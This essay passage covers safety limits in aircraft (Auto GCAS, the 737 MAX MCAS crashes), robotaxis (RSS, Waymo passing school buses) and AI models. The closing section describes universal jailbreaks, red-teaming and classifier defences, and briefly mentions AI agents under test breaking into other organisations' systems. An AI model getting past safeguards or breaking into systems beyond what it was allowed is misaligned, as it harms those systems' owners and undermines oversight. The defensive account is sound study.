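The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The page is undated, but an earlier count by the laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

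Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Auto GCAS acts late, when the pilot has almost no time left, so this judgement is easier than it would be for a system that acts early. The clearest cases involve pilots who could not have acted at all. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who had lost consciousness from g-forces when the system pulled his aircraft up. If the pilot was awake, someone has to decide whether he was about to pull up himself.

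A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 has not had a crash of this kind since Auto GCAS arrived. That is a strong record, but 11 emergencies without a failure are still consistent with a system that misses up to 24% of them (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Confirming that from service alone would take about 150 emergencies without a crash, so the 98% figure must be based on other evidence, such as tests and reconstructions of old accidents.

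The count also leaves out false activations and does not show whether pilots take more risks because the system is there. That possibility is worth checking, because the simulated car relied on its shield near the edge of the road.

### A function that pushed the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow (FAA, 2020). The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

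Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to improve handling and reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). There was also a commercial reason. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the MAX had to feel enough like older 737s for pilots to need no simulator training.

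MCAS was not a general safety shield designed to keep the aircraft out of a defined set of dangerous states. But it could move a powerful control surface without the pilot's request, based on readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor. The MAX has one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it. Once the pilots raised the flaps, the following cycle began:

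1. MCAS moved the stabilizer in the nose-down direction at 0.27 degrees a second, for up to 2.5 degrees.
2. The pilots moved it back with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
3. Their use of the switches reset MCAS. Five seconds later, with the sensor still reading high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. If the pilots reverse only part of each movement, the error builds up. For example, if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilots move it back 2 degrees each time, it is 2.5 degrees out of place after five rounds. Near the end, the flight recorder showed a force of 103 pounds on the column, although regulations allow no more than 75 pounds even for a short pull with both hands. All 189 people on board died.

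### How the hazard analysis missed it

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer lists the ways each function can fail and classifies each failure by its worst effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much further analysis it needs. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control of the aircraft or increase the pilots' workload.

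A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a failure in the next class, "hazardous", up to once in 10 million. The hazardous class also requires two analyses that Boeing did not have to do for MCAS. One works upwards from each part that could fail, and the other works downwards from the harm to its possible causes. KNKT concluded that the first could have identified MCAS's dependence on a single sensor.

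KNKT also estimated the sensors' actual failure rate. About 250 MAX aircraft, each with two sensors, had flown roughly 500,000 hours in total, with one sensor failure. That is one failure per million sensor hours, a tenth of the limit for the "major" class but ten times the limit for "hazardous". An estimate from one failure is very rough, but Boeing also had data from all 737s. It had counted 25 false or genuine stall warnings in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours, mostly due to sensor faults. On the MAX, a faulty sensor could push the nose down as well as cause the false warnings seen on older models.

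The classification depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds and then trim away the extra force on the column. MCAS would move the stabilizer only 0.81 degrees in those three seconds. The Lion Air pilots did react that quickly, by pulling back, but they needed to cancel the whole movement each time or switch off the stabilizer's electric motor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, and the accident crew never recognised it.

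Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. On the real flights, that sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

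During development, Boeing had also raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, so that it would also work at low speeds. The NTSB records that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change, while KNKT found that no simulated activation had reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to cancel each in turn.

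The error resembles the wrong inflow figure in the water tank's model, but it concerned how pilots would respond. The error also helped to hide the weakness. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would cope, the failure received a mild rating, so nobody had to do the analysis most likely to expose the problem.

### One landing and one crash

The day before, the aircraft had nearly crashed on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta with a different crew and the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat pointed out that it was diving. The captain switched off the stabilizer motor, then switched it back on. When the problem returned, he switched the motor off for the rest of the flight and continued to Jakarta, with the stick shaker going for 96 minutes.

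He reported the disagreeing instruments, but not the stick shaker or the switches. A duty manager took this for an everyday fault, and the safety department did not process the report until office hours the next morning, after the aircraft had crashed. KNKT classed the earlier flight as a serious incident that Indonesian law required it to investigate. A near miss like this is the least harmful way to learn about a hazard, but only if the report describes the hazard.

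After the crash, the FAA also studied the Denpasar flight and concluded that an average crew with no warning could identify the failure and handle it with existing procedures. One landing and one crash were weak evidence for this, since the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The crew that landed also had a third pilot to help.

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it told pilots how to recognise the failure and to leave the motor switched off. The FAA also instructed Boeing to change the software, but MCAS stayed as it was in the meantime, so the rule learned from the accident applied only to the pilots.

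Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. This time the crew identified the remedy, which was to use the stabilizer trim cutout switches. The first officer suggested this 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain agreed, according to the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

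Switching off the motor stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer tilted nose-down. The first officer tried to move it with the hand wheel but reported that this was not working. According to the NTSB, the recorded data suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The Ethiopian investigators, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by a false sensor reading. The NTSB contested their report two days after its release. Nobody disputes that MCAS acted on a bad reading in both accidents.

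### The repairs

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it return on 18 November 2020, after spending more than 60,000 hours on the review. These were the main changes to the aircraft's stabilizer controls:

| Fault | Change | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| One bad sensor could set off MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | The accidents |
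| MCAS could start again after each correction | It acts once, and can act again only after the angle of attack has fallen | The accidents |
| Repeated movements could overpower the pilot | It stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone | The accidents |
| A rare computer fault could drive the stabilizer | The two flight computers check each other's commands | The safety review |
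| Some stabilizer wires ran too close together | Boeing separated them | The safety review |

Engineers found the computer fault and the wiring problem before either had caused a 737 MAX to crash, which shows that analysis can find hazards in advance. But they only re-examined the whole system this closely after 346 people had died in crashes with other causes.

The sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees on both accident flights, so the new comparison would have kept MCAS off. If sensors fail independently at KNKT's rate of one in a million hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But one repair shop could miscalibrate both in the same way, and the comparison would not detect the error because the sensors would agree. The FAA therefore made airlines test the sensors on every aircraft before it flew again, and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also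 lists a readiness flight for each aircraft.

Like Auto GCAS, MCAS now does nothing when its information conflicts. Doing nothing is safe only if the aircraft flies acceptably without MCAS, so Boeing and the FAA tested how the aircraft behaves near a stall with and without the system. They also stopped assuming that pilots would react quickly, so safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must no longer depend on how fast the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. The alert for disagreeing sensors, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display, became standard.

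Boeing announced that the new software would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". Like Railway's promise after the PocketOS deletion, Boeing's promise is probably true but covers only a failure that had already happened.

### Analysis before flight, investigation after

Engineers specified the behaviour of both Auto GCAS and MCAS before pilots relied on them, so advance specification doesn't explain why Auto GCAS saved lives while MCAS caused deaths. Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is imminent and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. MCAS acted on an unconfirmed sensor reading and repeatedly overrode the pilots' corrections. It had passed its safety analysis before it caused the first failure, the crash of Lion Air 610, and every later correction to it came from the accidents.

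Certification is meant to catch such errors in two stages. Manufacturers analyse hazards before flight, and investigators examine what goes wrong afterwards. The investigators' findings can also correct the hazard analysis. After two crashes of one model, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners re-examine any assessment that assumes pilots will react immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions and to alert regulators abroad. If manufacturers follow the recommendation, the crashes will change how they write specifications for other models.

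Investigators need records to learn from a failure. The Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder held more than 73 hours of valid data but did not log MCAS activations. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau had to infer each one from other signs, such as the autopilot being off, the flaps being up and the stabilizer moving at exactly 0.27 degrees a second. Makers of protective functions can spare investigators this work by recording every activation. Investigators also need people to tell them what happened. International rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and exclude assigning blame, which gives pilots and engineers less reason to hide mistakes.

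Release is slow under this approach. Auto GCAS took nearly three decades to develop, and the Air Force first introduced it on certain versions of the F-16. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system on that aircraft, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). During the delay, pilots kept dying in the kind of crashes that the system prevents.

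The manufacturer must also state the conditions under which the aircraft may fly. A minimum equipment list identifies the parts that can be out of order on departure, and any part that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work. The FAA has continued to revise the MAX's list since the aircraft returned to service. These limits help only if people follow them. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft took off with a faulty airspeed indicator and altimeter, which the airline's rules did not allow.

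Finally, fixes are compulsory. An airline can't keep the old MCAS out of preference or to avoid the expense, and the FAA urged regulators in other countries to require the same changes. By contrast, Replit's accident gave Railway's customers no protection. But a compulsory fix can also spread the wrong lesson. The directive of November 2018 covered every 737 MAX within days, and four months later a crew who used the switches it recommended still could not save the aircraft.

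## Robotaxis, following distance and school buses

Boeing needed the regulator's approval before the repaired 737 MAX could carry passengers again. A robotaxi company can change its vehicles much faster. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, owns all its cars, and in November 2025 it updated the software in more than 3,000 of them within 12 days. One car's failure can therefore lead to a correction in every car, but the failures happen on public streets. Engineers have also tried to write limits for driverless cars in advance, and a well-known attempt starts with the distance to the car in front.

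### How far to stay behind

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
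3. Wait for others to give you the right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

RSS is designed to ensure that a car won't cause a crash and will allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such positions is not to drive.

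The rule against hitting a car from behind becomes a minimum distance:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

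Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s² during it and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most:

d = 10 + 0.4 + 21.5² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

At that speed the gap is a little over two seconds. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

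| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 68 m |

The rear car's software can use known values for its own brakes and response time, but it has to assume a limit on how hard the front car can brake. Suppose it assumes 8 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at 10. If the rear car is following at 43 metres and speeds up as much as allowed during its half-second response time, it will hit the front car at about 6 metres per second. If it holds its speed during that time, it will stop with 3 metres to spare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the safest assumption, that the front car could stop instantly, would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators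 to set the numbers, because the numbers determine what every driver may assume about the others.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may drive freely during the response time, as long as it doesn't exceed the assumed acceleration. It must then brake at the agreed rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction: each time the gap becomes too short, the rear car still has just enough room to brake, and braking ends in a safe gap or a standstill. As with Auto GCAS, the check works because one fallback action is always available. The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so it doesn't have to consider every way the traffic might develop.

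*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that move continuously, to prove that cars obeying the following-distance rule don't collide. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses monitors to measure where simulated cars depart from the model.

### From the formula to a standard

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote RSS because they thought nobody could establish safety by counting miles. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so at 30 miles per hour a driverless fleet would need about 30 million miles to show that it is as good, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times better. By the rule of three, both figures should be three times higher. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is less than 1% of 30 billion.

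Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't think simulated miles solve the problem. A simulator can correctly predict the accident rate of one driving program and still be wrong about the next version. The new version might make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their reactions.

The IEEE, an engineers' association, issued standard 2846 in April 2022. According to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, the standard's working group drew on RSS among other research, and about 30 member organisations had one vote each. The group has presented the standard to the UN's economic commission for Europe, the US road-safety regulator and Chinese officials. The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any safety model for a driverless car must consider, but it doesn't require RSS. A separate guide from 2024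 covers how to choose and check values for those assumptions.

According to the summary by the IEEE's working group, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. The formula for following distance has the same limit, since it assumes that the positions and speeds it uses are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately by requiring at least two independent systems that can each detect any object.

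RSS also doesn't cover traffic laws that forbid an action whether or not it would lead to a crash. A car that slowly passes a stopped school bus, ready to brake for any child, could satisfy all five RSS rules and still break the law.

### Passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped, so Waymo's engineers did not need an accident to learn this rule.

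On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta reached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. NHTSA, which regulates road safety, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

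FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported 19 violations by Waymo cars between the first day of school, 19 August, and 14 November. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras that record passing cars.

Waymo gave its explanation in the recall report it filed with the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure took several steps:

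1. A car stopped, or was about to stop, for a school bus.
2. New software for predicting what other vehicles intend to do made the car classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. An older feature, designed to keep the car out of the way of buses, made it drive on.
4. The car passed the bus while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

The new software was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and a company committee approved an urgent update on 30 October. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

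| Period | Software | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | Faulty release spreads through the fleet | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update | 5 |
| 18 November to mid-January 2026 | Every car has the update | 5 |

On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (2025) wrote to Waymo that its updates were clearly not working, because five violations had followed the company's reassuring letter of 5 November. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The violations are weaker evidence against the updates than they seem, because all five happened by 14 November, three days before the last car was updated, and cars with the old software may have been responsible.

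The later violations are much harder to explain away. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four of them to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to five in two months. The school holidays account for part of that drop, but the update probably helped.

On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during the hours the district named and whether it would issue a recall. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the district said Waymo had refused to stop. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. The recall changed nothing on the road because every car already had the update, but it put the fault and the remedy on the public record.

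The violations continued in 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* reports one in Austin on 25 March. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall had fixed the fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. In Austin's published figures, 19 of 24 incidents happened before then, so NHTSA must either know of many later incidents or be counting differently.

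Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That covers about 20 weeks of school, allowing for the summer holidays. At the rate Austin saw after the update, about one every two weeks, 20 weeks without a citation would be very unlikely, so the cars have almost certainly improved. But by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as one violation every six or seven weeks. Citations also depend on cameras, which some cities' buses may not have.

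### Why knowing the law was not enough

Waymo's software contained two sensible rules, one for staying stopped at school buses and one for not blocking buses, and the second overrode the first. The legal duty to stop was therefore not acting as a minimum that other rules could not override. The update reversed the priority. Before August the two rules had existed together without showing this fault, and then a change to a third part of the software brought them into conflict. A separate shield that kept the car from moving while a stop arm was out would not have depended on the car's predictions about the bus.

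Such a shield would still need to recognise the stop arm. The car in Atlanta approached from the bus's right, and the stop arm was on the bus's left. In December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test, during which Waymo collected data on light patterns. This suggests that its cars still had trouble telling when a bus's signals were active. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop before reaching it. The conflict between the rules explains why a car would stop and then leave, but it does not obviously explain why a car would fail to stop. Waymo linked 12 citations to the conflict, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least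 seven seem to have had another cause.

The violation of 12 January 2026 certainly did. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video:

1. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on the other side of an undivided road.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
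3. The Waymo car sent a message to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. An employee in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

The software behaved well until step 5: it defaulted to the safe option of stopping and consulted a person. But a system that asks a mentor depends on the mentor being right, and here one wrong answer was enough to release the car. Waymo could require a second employee to confirm a "No", or keep the car waiting while its own sensors still suggest a school bus. Either measure would sometimes hold up traffic behind an ordinary parked bus. In a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA (2025) had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which a car or an employee may decide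 to pass a stopped school bus.

Rare scenes are a less convincing explanation, because Waymo says that its cars deal with thousands of school buses safely every week. The failures are rare, which makes them hard to catch in a short test. If a car wrongly passed one bus in 1,000, to use invented numbers, a test with 200 encounters would have about an 82% chance of showing no failure. A four-hour session in a parking lot could easily miss such a fault, and it would also lack the other traffic that might provoke it. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed the session.

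### Fewer crashes and the same mistake

Waymo's usual answer to questions about school buses is that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The evidence for this is good. Waymo publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Fewer than expected from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
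| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% |

By these figures, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it checks the serious ones against police records. The human figures come from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, covering only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

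Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 75%. The figure for serious injuries contains no such correction. Waymo acknowledges that no perfectly matched comparison exists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did an independent analysis with older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that the researchers judged a person would probably have reported to the police. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had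 mileage only for Waymo because companies don't have to disclose it, so nobody can calculate the same rates for its competitors.

Waymo's cars hit nobody in any of the school bus violations, so the violations don't affect these averages, which count only crashes. A fleet could illegally pass every stopped school bus and still have an excellent crash record until it hit a child. By January 2026, children were visible in seven of 22 recorded violations, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

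Waymo's safety chief also said that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since Austin issues thousands of citations to human drivers for the same offence. But the two counts can't be compared fairly without knowing how many buses each group encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its number.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, compared repeat citations. About 98% of drivers cited in the first semester received only one citation, while Waymo received 24. This isn't a fair test of skill, because one person meets few school buses and a fleet meets thousands, but it does point to how a fleet's errors differ from people's. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, for many reasons. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in it can recur wherever the same conditions arise until the company corrects it.

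A better average safety record is a good reason to let the fleet operate, but it doesn't settle whether the fleet should have driven near Austin's school buses that winter. The pause the district wanted was a crude limit set in advance, covering more than eight hours of each school day. It would not have required the cars to recognize stop arms or rank rules, but it would have blocked thousands of harmless trips and probably moved some of them to human drivers, who crash more. A narrower limit, such as keeping the cars off streets with a scheduled bus stop around pick-up time, might have blocked far fewer trips.

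### One program in 3,000 cars

Waymo had corrected this fault in every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case on 22 September. It received at least 12 citations in that time, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's cars shared the correction much as Shperberg and colleagues' simulated agents shared a table of mistakes, whereas a citation to one human driver in Austin did not make the others more careful.

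An update can spread faults as well as corrections. The August release brought the conflict between the two rules to cars that had not shown it before. A shared table of forbidden actions keeps its old entries as new ones are added, but a new version of driving software can get wrong something the old version got right. Every release therefore needs testing against past failures, including violations of rules the company considers settled.

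The correction also addressed only the cause Waymo's engineers had found. It stopped cars from leaving to clear the way for a bus, but it could not have prevented the violation of 12 January, when the car left because of an employee's answer. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected the work to take 12 to 14 months.

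A company can learn only from failures that somebody notices, and a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone leaves no crash report. Waymo found what it now lists as the first case through its own monitoring, but much of the evidence came from cameras that Austin had installed in 2024 to catch human drivers. In a city without such cameras, the company has to detect these failures itself, and outsiders can do little to check whether it does.

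In the meantime, the risk falls on people who had not agreed to test an update, including the children crossing the road and the Atlanta bus drivers, whose district told them to take extra care near scheduled stops when they saw a Waymo car. Blad also reports that on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

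The comparison with a human driver starts from the car's speed at that moment. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour could have stopped completely in the same distance from just under 16. By Waymo's figures, driving about one mile per hour slower might have prevented the collision. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including their speed. A company can set a speed limit in advance for streets where parked cars could hide a child, without needing a collision to show that the limit is necessary. RSS has a rule for places with limited visibility.

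Waymo reportedly plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If a fleet that size had a fault like the one in August and the company again took eight weeks to correct it, Waymo would receive about 60 citations instead of 12. A larger fleet would also reveal the fault sooner, but only if someone were watching for it. Waymo could limit early failures by installing each new release on a small part of the fleet first and comparing how those cars and the rest behave at stopped school buses. Even then, it would need about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000.

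## How AI companies set limits on their models and agents

AI companies have tried to limit the danger that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon, though no such catastrophe is known to have happened. They can't count on getting a harmless warning first, like the one Waymo's engineers could learn from when its cars passed school buses without hitting anyone. For coding agents, the companies combine fixed boundaries with a trained classifier. In 2026 they also tightened the limits on their own research after agents under test broke into other organisations' systems.

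### Safeguards switched on while the risk was unknown

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), because of concerns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections. Its policy sets capability thresholds in advance, and the stricter level applies if a model reaches a threshold or if the company hasn't yet shown that the model is far enough below it.

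This policy fails closed, because doubt about a model has the same effect as a bad test result. Boeing, by contrast, assumed that pilots would cope with a faulty MCAS.

Anthropic started work on its ASL-3 protections before it expected to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company thought a model in the near future might. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Later models made the protections more necessary. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a report on the model's safety tests) treats that model as having reached the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A higher threshold covers novel weapons, and in November the company judged that Claude Mythos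 5.2 had not crossed it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. People still decide what counts as sufficient. An internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

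The ASL-3 limit narrowly targets extended help with the whole process of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what is possible without a language model. The protections mainly guard against *universal jailbreaks*, methods that repeatedly get past the safeguards and let an attacker extract a long chain of instructions. They don't try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. A broader limit would block many more students and doctors.

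ASL-3 also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. One protection limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit works regardless of who the thief is or how they got in. A filter on conversations is harder to get right because it has to recognise dangerous requests.

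### A filter trained on invented examples

Anthropic could not wait for a record of real weapons projects to train such a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how its researchers did without one:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of rules describing which content is harmful and which is allowed.
2. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers of both kinds.
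3. The researchers add variations of these examples and a large pool of harmless text, which helps to keep false blocks down.
4. They train two classifiers. One checks the user's requests. The other checks the model's answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through.

The company can edit the rules and generate new examples if its view of the danger changes. The first version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and required 23.7% more computation.

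Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a refusal rate of 0.05%. The new classifier evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the old one examined outputs alone. A classifier that uses little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. If the first check takes 1 unit of computation, the second takes 100, and 1% of exchanges go on to the second, the average is 2 units instead of 100. The full system also uses simple detectors that read the model's internal activity, and it needs a fortieth as much computation as the basic conversation classifier.

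Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking this system. No attack drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives, though some attacks may have drawn out some of the answers. If each hour counts as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours of effort. This is less reassuring than it would be in surgery, because attackers learn from each other's attempts and thousands of people can copy a single success.

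### Learning the disguises

In 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed a different approach called *rapid response*. A company accepts that some attacks will get through, watches for them, and uses a few examples of each to generate many similar ones and retrain its filter. With one example of each type of attack, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

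Rapid response alone does not stop the first attack of each type, and ASL-3 uses it as a supplement. Anthropic's constitution specifies the harm in advance, and the company learns new ways of disguising it from the attacks it discovers. It pays outsiders to find these attacks through a bug bounty, so the first person to break the filter may be a tester who reports it. Sangfor's guardrail is a later commercial version of the same idea.

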